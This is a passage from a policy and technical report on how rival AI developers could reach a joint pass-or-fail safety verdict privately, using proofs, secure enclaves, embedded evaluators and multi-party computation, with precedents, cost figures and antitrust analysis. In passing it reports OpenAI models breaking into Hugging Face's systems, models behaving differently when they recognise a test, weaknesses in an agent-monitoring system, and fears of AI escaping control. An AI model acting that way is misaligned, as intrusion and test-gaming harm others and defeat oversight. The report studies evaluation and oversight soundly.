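As with the compressed model in the enclave, the proof is about a converted version of the model. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B picks the same most likely token as the original in 86.3% of positions. Converted versions of two other models scored within 1.7 points of the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. A difference of that size could still put a developer whose original model scores 81 below a threshold of 80. Developers would also have to offer customers the converted version, or the proof would be about a model that nobody uses.

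Unlike an enclave, these proofs reveal the questions, because D has to see a question to run its model on it. The evaluator can wait until all four developers have committed to their weights and then give everyone the questions at once. Nobody could change a model in response, but the next test would need 400 new questions of the same difficulty. An enclave is therefore better for a test with dangerous or expensive questions. A proof suits a test whose questions are easy to replace, especially between countries that do not trust the same chip manufacturer.

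### Evaluators inside the company

Enclaves and proofs cover only the model that the developer submits, but embedded evaluators can look for other models. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends giving these evaluators access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents, usually in its offices. They can ask which models exist, look at how the company uses them, and follow up on anything unexpected.

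The risk may also arise before a model is finished. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught the incident in which OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A joint verdict based only on released models would miss such problems too.

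There is little experience with embedded evaluators so far. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks testing part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. That summer, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. According to Charnock and colleagues, the investigators could not query the model involved and had to leave much of the analysis to unreliable AI agents. Neither project involved measuring a score against a threshold.

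More lasting arrangements began in the autumn. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access and was also working with SecureBio and Accenture. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised.

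How far a signed score from such an evaluator can be trusted depends on the evaluator's independence. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, demands that developers neither own the evaluators nor make their payment depend on the findings. It also calls for several evaluation organisations per developer, which would allow a requirement for two signatures on each score.

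In a pilot, METR came close to serving as a single evaluator for all the developers. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. METR stated that no further redactions affected its published conclusions, except where the report said otherwise. The pilot examined the risks from AI agents inside the companies and did not compare scores with a common threshold. But it is the best evidence here that competitors will let one outside body examine their confidential systems over the same period, and it required no cryptography.

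No method yet shows that the testers drew out all four models' abilities equally well, whoever runs the tests. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, and an accurate record of the test might not show this. Embedded evaluators are more likely to detect these problems than a program that only counts correct answers, because they can examine how the developer trained the model and compare its behaviour in the test with its behaviour in everyday use.

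The methods work best together. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to confirm or refute specific safety claims by the developer, and "our model scores at least 80 on this test" could be one such claim. An evaluator at D would find out which models D has, choose which to test, and launch the enclave that grades them and signs the flag. The evaluator would return regularly to check that D had not started using a model that the enclave had not graded.

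## Measured costs and earlier uses in other fields

Once each developer has a signed flag, combining the flags takes very little communication. With a public threshold, the flag protocol needs six multiplications for four developers and twelve for ten. In each multiplication, every developer sends two masked numbers to every other developer. At 16 bytes per number, the whole group sends about 2 kilobytes with four developers and 35 kilobytes with ten. Sharing the inputs and adding tags against tampering increase the total, but it stays tiny.

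The preparation takes more traffic and time, mainly because Beaver triples require a lot of both to make securely. *SoK* (2026), a survey paper on joint machine learning, reports measurements of MASCOT, a protocol that protects an honest party even if all the others are malicious. With two parties, the preparation needed about 1,000 times as much traffic as the calculation and, on a local network, took about 1,000 times as long. The functions measured, such as square roots and logarithms, were harder to compute than a safety verdict. If the same ratio applied to ten developers, they would exchange about 35 megabytes, which takes seconds on an office connection and could be done days ahead.

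### Comparing secret numbers

If the threshold is secret, the developers need to compute comparisons as well as multiplications. In *Efficient Multi-Party Secure Comparison over Different Domains with Preprocessing Assistance*, Wang, Chang and colleagues (2026) call comparisons one of the main bottlenecks in MPC. Preparing for a comparison can take dozens of times more resources than carrying it out.

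The broadest measurements come from another survey labelled *SoK*, by De Viti, Anand and colleagues (2025). They ran 25 protocols in MP-SPDZ, which lets a programmer write a calculation once and run it under different protocols. Most runs used three machines with one processor core each.

In one experiment, the parties compared 250 pairs of 512-bit numbers in roughly a tenth of a second. Yao's garbled circuits, which assume semi-honest parties, were faster on a fast network than a protocol that tolerates one malicious party out of three. They were slower on a slow network because they send far more data. Protecting against malicious parties therefore does not always take more time.

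Adding parties slows the calculation. With three to eight parties, 1,024 comparisons took up to about ten seconds under the protocols that De Viti and colleagues tested, all of which assume an honest majority. Four to ten developers would need only one comparison each. Among protocols that protect against a malicious majority, Tinier, which works on binary digits, was the fastest for comparisons. It was slower than others at multiplication. LowGear, which generates the triples used in multiplication more efficiently, was the fastest at multiplying large tables of numbers.

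All these machines were in one cluster, so the times leave out the delay between distant offices. That delay depends mostly on how often the parties must wait for each other's messages. According to Wang and colleagues, a comparison protocol from 2006 needs 44 such rounds once the inputs are ready, one from 2009 needs five, and their own needs two. If a message takes a tenth of a second to arrive, the waits total 4.4, 0.5 and 0.2 seconds. The flag protocol needs perhaps seven rounds, so developers on different continents would have their verdict in about a second.

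Wang and colleagues reduce the number of rounds by adding a dealer, an outside party that hands out the random material beforehand and takes no part in the calculation. Their protocols ran 1.79 to 19.4 times as fast as existing software. The speedup was largest on a wide-area network with few comparisons at a time, which is the developers' situation. But if the dealer colluded with even one developer, the two could remove the masks from the others' inputs. The developers would save only a few seconds per quarterly verdict, which is too little to justify that risk.

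Running the safety test itself under MPC would require far more computation than the verdict. A language model with 8 billion weights performs roughly 8 billion multiplications per token, so a test with 400 answers of 200 tokens each takes about 640 trillion, compared with six for the verdict. De Viti and colleagues timed the multiplication of two tables of 128 by 128 numbers, which contains about 2 million multiplications. The test would require as many multiplications as about 300 million of these tasks. Even at a hundredth of a second each, they would take 35 days, and a language model needs many other operations too. The enclave prototype described earlier would need about 12 hours for the same test, so it makes sense to use MPC only for combining the results.

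### The Leiden experiment

The closest known experiment to a joint safety verdict is a bachelor's thesis from Leiden University. Cordova Niewold (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Collaborative Vulnerability Assessment using Secure Multi-Party Computation*, imagined organisations that want to know how exposed they are as a group to cyberattacks, but do not want to show each other their weaknesses. Each organisation enters four whole numbers:

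- the severity of its software vulnerabilities, from 0 to 100
- its number of unpatched critical vulnerabilities
- its average delay in installing patches, in days
- how exposed the affected systems are, from 0 to 100

The program multiplies the severity by 4 and the other three numbers by 2, then adds the results. A higher score means more danger. An organisation with the values 80, 5, 30 and 70 gets a risk score of 530, which is above the threshold of 500. The program reveals the group's average, the number of organisations at or above the threshold, the highest score, and an alert if at least k organisations reach the threshold.

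With k = 1, a single organisation over the limit would trigger this alert, so it would be the same as the developers' veto verdict. Cordova Niewold used higher values of k, which makes the alert a k-of-n rule. The times in the table include the preparation.

| Organisations | At or above 500 | Number needed for an alert | Alert | Time | Data sent by all parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2 | No | 0.01 seconds | 0.13 megabytes |
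| 5 | 1 | 2 | No | 0.03 seconds | 0.85 megabytes |
| 10 | 3 | 3 | Yes | 0.10 seconds | 4.5 megabytes |
| 25 | 9 | 8 | Yes | 1.17 seconds | 62 megabytes |
| 50 | 25 | 15 | Yes | 5.95 seconds | 475 megabytes |

Ten developers could run the computation easily. Going from 10 organisations to 50 multiplied the time by 59 and the traffic by 105, and a run with 100 failed because the computer could not start enough threads. An agreement that included hundreds of smaller AI companies would need a different design, such as one in which a few servers do the computation for everyone.

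These times are too favourable for a real deployment. All the parties ran on one computer, with no network delay between them, and used a protocol based on Shamir's shares that assumes semi-honest parties and an honest majority. Cordova Niewold first tried MASCOT, which would have protected against malicious parties, but could not get it to compile. The scores were synthetic, and the weights in the formula were chosen for the experiment rather than taken from a tested risk model. The thesis shows that a student can build such a system with free software, but gives no evidence that organisations would enter their real numbers.

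The program's outputs can also reveal more together than they do separately. In the run with three organisations, the average was 480, the highest score was 644, and one organisation was above the threshold of 500. The organisation with 644 can work out that the other two scores add up to 796. Since both are below 500, each must be between 297 and 499. Developers who copied this program should delete every output except the alert.

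### Danish sugar beet

The parties that supply the data do not have to do the computing. In January 2008, about 1,200 Danish farmers submitted secret bids to an auction run by three servers. Bogetoft, Christensen and colleagues write in *Secure Multiparty Computation Goes Live?* that, to the best of their knowledge, this was the first large-scale practical use of MPC.

The farmers held contracts to deliver sugar beet to Danisco, the only company in Denmark that processed it. The European Union had cut its support for sugar beet, so production had to move to the farms where it paid best, and the farmers needed a market for their contracts. Each farmer stated how much they would buy or sell at every possible price. The auction had to find the price at which supply came closest to demand.

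These bids showed how productive a farm was and how well it was doing. Danisco could have used that information when it renegotiated the contracts, so farmers were reluctant to let it act as auctioneer. But Danisco administered the contracts, some of which served as security for farmers' debts to the company, so the auction could not leave it out. Hiring a consultancy as auctioneer would have been expensive. Instead, Danisco, the growers' association DKS and a research project called SIMAP each ran one server.

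The servers added up supply and demand in secret and then searched for the price by repeatedly halving the range. At each step they compared total demand with total supply at the middle price and published which was larger. These comparisons revealed nothing extra, because anyone who knows the final price can work them out. The published result was the price and the amounts that farmers bought or sold at it. The computation took about thirty minutes, and the result involved around 25,000 tons, according to ERCIM News' *Trading Sugar Beet Quotas*.

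The system did not protect against malicious bidders. Bogetoft and colleagues considered that risk too small to justify adding protection, because farmers wanted the auction to work and would have had to take apart the bidding software to attack the system, but they designed a protected version for later use. Unlike a test score, a bid has no true value to check it against. A farmer who entered a false bid would only have risked trading on bad terms.

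No breach of the auction is known, but any two of the three operators could have combined their shares and read the bids. Danisco would have needed help from the growers' association or the researchers to do this. None of the three seriously suspected the others of planning an attack, but rival AI developers may trust each other less.

In a survey after they had bid, 78% of the farmers agreed that it was important to keep their bids confidential. Bogetoft and colleagues see another benefit: Danisco and the growers did not have to agree on who could see the bids and who was liable for a leak, as they would have with an ordinary auctioneer. AI developers might value this too, because none of them would want to be responsible for storing a rival's results.

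### Wages in Boston

Employers in Boston have used MPC repeatedly. In 2013 the city's mayor pledged to close the gender pay gap, and the Boston Women's Workforce Council asked employers to sign a compact in support. Measuring the gap required payroll data that employers were unwilling to disclose. Support for the compact picked up again after researchers at Boston University completed a pilot of an MPC system in June 2015, and by March 2016, 110 employers had signed, according to Boston University's *Calculating Gender Pay Equity*.

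Employers enter their figures in a web application that encrypts them, and the Council sees only the combined results. *Secure multi-party computation for analytics deployed as a lightweight web application*, the designers' own paper, reports that participants need minimal expertise and no special equipment. The Council has continued to measure the gap every two years, and Massachusetts later chose Boston University to build a similar platform for a new wage law, as the university's *BU Data Platform Will Help Massachusetts* reports. This is the best evidence that ordinary organisations can keep such a procedure going for years.

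The computation cannot detect false payroll data. The Council has trained employers to prepare their data, but mistakes are hard to find afterwards because nobody sees the individual entries. *Tackling the Wage Gap with Code* (Brown) describes an early report covering 112,600 employees, which found that women earned 77 cents for every dollar earned by men, a gap of 23 cents. *The Boston Women's Workforce Council Finds a 30% Decline* (Wojtanik, 2023) reports the Council's 2023 announcement that the gap had fallen from 30 cents to 21. The averages alone do not show how much of these shifts came from changes in pay, a different mix of employers, or errors in the data.

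### A proposal for banks

In *Privacy-Preserving Methods for Sharing Financial Risk Exposures* (2012), Emmanuel Abbe, Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo proposed a use that is closer to safety. Regulators want to know whether many banks are exposed to the same danger, such as a fall in property prices, but banks treat their positions as trade secrets. The proposed protocols would let banks compute totals, correlations and measures of concentration without a trusted third party. No banks are known to have adopted them.

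A small example shows why the choice of statistics would matter. Suppose three banks have lent $50 billion, $30 billion and $20 billion against commercial property. They publish the total, $100 billion, and a common concentration index, the sum of the squared market shares, which is 0.38. The largest bank can subtract its own loans and solve two equations to find that its rivals have lent $30 billion and $20 billion, but not which rival lent which amount.

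A bank could also enter false numbers, but bank supervisors can already inspect its books and could check the inputs against them. At an AI developer, an embedded evaluator would have to do this checking.

### What a false input could achieve

None of these cases produced a pass-or-fail verdict with serious consequences for those who failed. The auction had real consequences, but farmers traded only at prices they had accepted in advance. The Boston results put some pressure on employers in general but did not single any out. The Leiden alert came closest to a verdict, but no decision depended on it.

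The participants had much less reason to lie than a developer that has failed a safety test, and a single false input would have had less effect. If a Boston employer with 1,000 of the 112,600 employees had overstated its women's pay by 10%, the average for women would have risen by only about 0.1%. Under a veto rule, however, one false input from D turns a "no" into a "yes".

| | What a participant could gain from a false input | Effect of one false input | What follows from the output |
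|---|---|---|---|
| Sugar-beet auction | Perhaps a slightly better price, at the risk of a bad trade | Usually small among 1,200 bidders | Farmers buy and sell contracts |
| Boston wage study | Very little, because the results name no employer | Small, except for a very large employer | A public report |
| Proposal for banks | A lower published total, which could delay new regulation | Large if the bank is large | Nothing so far |
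| Joint safety verdict | Permission to release a model | Can reverse the verdict | Every developer waits, or none does |

The cases therefore support the claim that rivals will submit secret data to a joint calculation, but they provide little evidence on whether rivals would submit true data when a bad result would harm them. The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit organisation, also notes in *PETs in Practice* that there are still relatively few case studies of MPC to learn from.

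Boston began with a pilot, and developers could do the same by running the protocol on old models' scores, when nothing depends on the verdict. A trial would uncover faulty software and unclear rules, but it would not test honesty, because D has no reason to lie about a model it has already withdrawn.

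## Laws, contracts and stated positions: may competitors do this, and who would run it

Even a pilot on withdrawn models would bring competitors together to discuss their products, and competition law limits what they may tell each other and agree to do. In the United States, the main rule is Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But some kinds, such as agreements between rivals to fix prices or limit output, are usually illegal per se, regardless of why the companies made them.

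To reach a joint verdict, developers exchange information and usually agree on what they will do with the result. Hiding the scores makes the exchange easier to defend but does almost nothing to help defend the agreement.

### Exchanging the results

*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) explains that competitors who know each other's future prices or product plans can coordinate without a formal agreement. Its examples of sensitive information include projected release dates. Sharing safety scores can reveal similar information, because a score just below the threshold hints that a release will be delayed.

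Felstead does not discuss procedures that hide the scores, and no court or agency is known to have considered one. His reasoning suggests that such procedures would be legally safer than an open exchange of scores. If the result is "no", A, B and C cannot be sure whose model will be late. If it is "yes", every developer learns that its rivals have all passed the test, which is also commercially useful. But if the group publishes the result, customers and regulators learn this at the same time.

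This protection covers only what passes through the protocol. Before the first run, the developers have to agree on the questions, the settings and the software, and their engineers could easily reveal what the next model can do or when it is due. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, a legal commentary, describes discussions of model capabilities and release timing as closer to violating antitrust law than exchanges about specific vulnerabilities. The developers could avoid most of these conversations if an outside evaluator talked to each of them separately.

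The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives developers some antitrust protection when they design the test together. It requires courts to apply the rule of reason to qualifying research ventures and to the work of standards organisations. Those that notify the authorities can limit any damages to the actual loss, instead of the usual triple amount. Felstead expects jointly designed safety tests to qualify. But the Act excludes agreements that restrict the supply of a product, so it would not cover a promise to hold back a model.

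### Agreeing to wait

If a "no" result obliges all four developers to delay their next models, D's failure keeps A, B and C's models off the market even though they met the threshold. In form, this is an agreement among competitors to limit output, and it restricts A's customers just as much whether or not A knows D's score.

Felstead assessed the four versions of coordinated pausing that Alaga and Schuett had described. A private verdict could play a part in each.

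| Arrangement | Felstead's assessment under US law | Possible use of a private verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure | Little risk, because there is no agreement | Developers learn the verdict and respond separately |
| Developers sign a contract to pause | Considerable risk that it is illegal per se | A "no" triggers the pause |
| Each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who triggers the pauses | Easier to defend, but one developer's failure still restricts the others | The auditor signs the scores or announces the verdict |
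| A law requires the pause | No violation | A regulator uses the verdict as the trigger |

The first arrangement is the only one that developers could adopt now with little legal risk, but it doesn't assure any of them that the others will wait. The features that would provide this assurance also increase the legal risk. Felstead points out that commitments, notices, checks and penalties make a pause effective but also prove to a court that the companies had an agreement. Public auditability adds to the risk, because a public board showing four signed commitments and a proof of the verdict would give a plaintiff strong evidence.

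Safety may not be a valid defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, the society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition produces better results. Felstead sees some room to distinguish AI from that case, since a catastrophe would mostly harm people who had bought nothing from the developers. Courts also sometimes decline to apply the per se rule to unfamiliar types of arrangement. But the developers would then face the rule of reason, under which public safety justifications also do badly, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*.

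A company's lawyers have to consider the cost of a lawsuit even if they expect to win. State attorneys general and private plaintiffs can sue regardless of what the federal agencies think, and customers who prove losses of $100 million can claim $300 million.

The developers could lower the legal risk if each promised only to withhold its own model while that model was below the threshold. If only D's model fell short, A, B and C could release theirs while D waited, and the joint verdict would show whether every model on the market met the threshold. This looks more like a safety standard than a limit on output, but competitors would still be agreeing to keep some products from customers, so some risk would remain. The narrower agreement also would not produce the general pause that some of its supporters want.

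### Guidance or an exemption

The two federal antitrust agencies, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), issued joint guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2000 and withdrew them in December 2024. Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, voted against the withdrawal, as Felstead notes in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026). In 2026 the agencies opened a public inquiry into replacing the guidelines, and RAND, the Competitive Enterprise Institute and several others asked the agencies to address AI safety.

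Restoring the old text would not be enough. Its "safety zones" covered groups with at most 20% of a market, and research ventures that faced at least three comparable independent efforts. A joint verdict is most useful when every leading developer takes part, but then there may be no comparable effort outside the group.

Officials have shown little enthusiasm for an exemption. In September 2026 Ferguson said that combining regulation with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that it would protect the leading companies from new competitors. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argued that the law does not prohibit legitimate work on safety. Stanley Woodward, the division's current head, offered to meet any frontier laboratory with a concern, and the department was reportedly considering new guidance.

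Most of the antitrust experts who responded in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption but welcomed guidance. The Chamber, a business association, picked this handful of unnamed contributors, so their views are weak evidence of opinion in the profession. Several recommended business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies how it would respond to a specific plan. Just Security objects that such letters often take months. That delay is a serious drawback when companies discover an urgent threat, but it matters much less for a quarterly verdict that they can plan a year ahead.

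The main argument for legislation is that neither guidelines nor letters bind private plaintiffs or the states. Cybersecurity provides a precedent. The agencies announced in 2014 that antitrust law was no obstacle to sharing information about threats, but companies remained uncertain, and in 2015 Congress passed an explicit exemption.

Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced a similar bill for AI on 23 July 2026. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* contains one exemption for exchanging information and another for agreements to delay or limit the development or release of AI. A joint verdict would rely on the first and a joint delay on the second. Both apply only to listed risks, which include weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of human control and theft by hostile states. The developers would have to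 meet several conditions:

- Before a joint delay, they must notify the Justice Department in writing of the specific risk and the scope of the restriction. They do not need its approval, and the notice stays secret.
- A company that receives information must have internal controls that limit its use for other purposes.
- If someone sues, the developers must prove that they acted in good faith and, apart from an insubstantial part, only to reduce a listed risk.
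- Even then, the attorney general can ask a court to stop the delay by showing that it is likely to increase the overall risk, for instance because a less careful developer would overtake them.

A one-bit verdict makes the internal controls easy, because there is little information to misuse. The notice is harder, because if a single test covers several dangers, a "no" does not show which one caused it. Some of the prompts in Google's double-blind pilot, for example, concerned hate speech and self-harm, which the bill does not list as risks. Developers who wanted the bill's protection would do better to run a separate test for each listed danger, although every extra verdict reveals a little more about the scores. Secrecy also makes it harder to prove good faith, since A cannot show the court that any model failed, although D could do so by opening its commitment to the judge.

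The bill had apparently not become law by mid-November, when the Chamber of Commerce was still asking its experts whether AI companies needed an exemption. Its progress before then is unclear. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 17 September that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year, before further negotiations. *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure* (Asianet Newsable), relying on Bloomberg, reported that the proposal had become part of the defence bill. If the exemption passes, it will protect developers only from US antitrust law, so an agreement that included companies or customers in Europe or China would have to satisfy the law there too.

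It is also uncertain how much antitrust law is holding developers back. Just Security calls it a central factor but concedes that commercial pressure and personal rivalries play a part. The article's authors had worked on the proposal behind the bill. The companies have taken different positions. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September that the company saw no need for a waiver to discuss safety with Anthropic and Google (NDTV Profit, *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*). Amodei asked for a narrow waiver. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, then reported on 7 October that AI companies had sought a broad exemption that would let them slow down together. Lehane's statement is compatible with that request if the talks he described were about safety practices and not a joint slowdown, the same distinction as between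 exchanging results and agreeing to wait.

### Who would set the test and announce the verdict

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, already has an information-sharing agreement among its members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Neither Elon Musk's SpaceXAI nor any start-up is a member. The Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, testified that antitrust concerns had kept members from even discussing how to counter distillation, in which a rival trains its model on the outputs of theirs. The Forum is therefore unlikely to administer a joint pause without new legal protection.

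A second industry body may follow. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on one with Anthropic and Google, modelled on the organisation that oversees US brokers (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). The companies hoped to launch it by early 2027 without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. The body was provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and does not seem to have launched by early December.

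The fullest account of the plan is 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. The body would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, set out how companies should carry out their voluntary commitments, and accredit auditors. This work would supply much of what a cryptographic protocol lacks, namely a common test, a fixed threshold and evaluators whose signatures can be trusted. The founders had not decided whether the body should test models itself. If it did, it could serve as the human intermediary.

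Limited membership is a weakness of this plan. Meta and many developers of open models were not expected to be in the first round of evaluations, and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards, as ETV Bharat reported in *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). A "yes" from three companies would not show whether the others meet the threshold. Some people in the industry also fear that the standards would keep competitors out. If the three founders choose a threshold that their own models meet easily but a newcomer's model does not, the joint verdict would become the moat that Ferguson described.

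A government institute would not have this conflict of interest. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tests models, although people in the industry doubt that it has enough money and expertise for the most complex ones. Australia's government announced on 10 November that it would legislate for a regulator that could enforce independent evaluation of frontier models. According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), there is no draft law yet, and the announcement gives no thresholds for which companies or models it covers.

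A law requiring developers to stop if they fall below a safety threshold would remove most of the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. It would also remove much of the need for a joint verdict, since a regulator with the power to test each model could learn that D had failed and restrict D alone. A joint verdict would still be useful between countries that do not accept each other's inspectors.

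With MPC, the developers could also do without a central body, but they would still need people to write the questions, sign the scores and settle disputes. Felstead thinks that an independent auditor with objective tests and no discretion would strengthen the argument in court for the rule of reason. Four competitors who ran everything themselves would keep their secrets but lose that advantage. It therefore seems best for an independent body to write the rules, for outside evaluators to sign the results, and for the developers' own protocol only to combine them.

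### The fight over what evaluators may publish

Evaluators can sign a result only if their contracts allow it. Anthropic and OpenAI had most publicly welcomed outside evaluators. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in September 2026 that they should be able to publish key findings without editorial control, and OpenAI had promised them editorial independence. But in October Reuters reported, citing two unnamed people familiar with the companies' negotiations with evaluators, that as recently as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what the evaluators could publish.

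Anthropic and OpenAI both disputed parts of this account. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before decide for themselves what to publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI denied seeking approval over full reports. It said it redacts confidential information and that evaluators may then disclose whether the redactions were major. By 8 October, the talks between Anthropic and some evaluators had reportedly progressed.

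The episode shows that public commitments are limited evidence of how a company will behave. They record what a company is willing to promise, and a contract records what it is allowed to do, but outsiders learn how it treats an unwelcome finding only when there is one. The developers' conditional promises to slow down have the same limitation.

The companies reasonably worry that an evaluator with access to their internal systems could take what it learns to a competitor. They have discussed having employees watch the evaluators, and barring anyone embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. The second measure would prevent a single team from measuring all four scores, so each developer would need its own evaluator and MPC would combine the results. The need to combine results from separate evaluators is a stronger practical reason for the protocol than the secrecy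 of the totals alone.

The contracts would have to leave each evaluator free to sign a failure and to announce that a developer has prevented it from signing. A contract that Reuters saw lets evaluators publish confidential information only with the developer's consent. If such a clause covered the signed flag, D could keep its own failure out of the calculation.

### Whether one bit is enough

The most serious objection to a private verdict is that outsiders need the evidence behind it. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues this about the risk that people lose control of AI. Cotra helped write METR's report on the Hugging Face incident, but the essay gives her own views. She argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system would try to escape human control, and that good results on existing tests may only show that training taught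 the model to do well on them. Companies also do not yet make claims precise enough for anyone to verify. She therefore thinks investigators should produce much more evidence before they concentrate on verification, and publish as much of it as they can.

Cotra expects three benefits from publication. Companies would learn about their rivals' practices in enough detail to copy them, which is hard to arrange in private for legal and social reasons. Scientists outside the industry, who bear the risk but have less to gain from speed, could help set standards. Readers could judge whether an evaluator had done a good job, which would make it harder for companies to hire friendly evaluators.

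A one-bit verdict provides none of this. It could even do harm by making an untested standard seem mathematically certain. Rivals would also learn nothing from D's failure that could help them make their own models safer.

The objection is weaker for dangers that are better understood and easier to measure. It is easier to test whether a model gives detailed help with a known weapon than whether it would deceive its developers. Cotra also eventually wants common standards enforced across the industry and internationally, and someone will have to check that companies comply with them. A private check could do this for companies that refuse to show their scores. It suits a later stage than the one she describes, or a narrower set of dangers.

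The verdict also only partly addresses the developers' concerns. It protects their scores from publication, but the dispute that Reuters described is mostly about reports on how their systems work, and a person familiar with past dealings said that this information can overlap with what outsiders need to judge the risk. An evaluator also has to see inside the company before signing a verdict, so the fear of leaks through the evaluator's staff remains. A company might even offer the verdict in place of a report it would rather not see published.

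An agreement could prevent that by requiring both. The developers would publish the test method and the evaluators' reports, with redactions that the evaluators mark and describe, and keep only the totals and the dangerous questions secret. They could also promise to open their score commitments once the models were no longer in use, when the scores would be much less useful to rivals and attackers. That would often be too late for Cotra's purposes, since companies may have built several more generations of models by then, but researchers could at least find out whether the threshold had separated safe models from dangerous ones.
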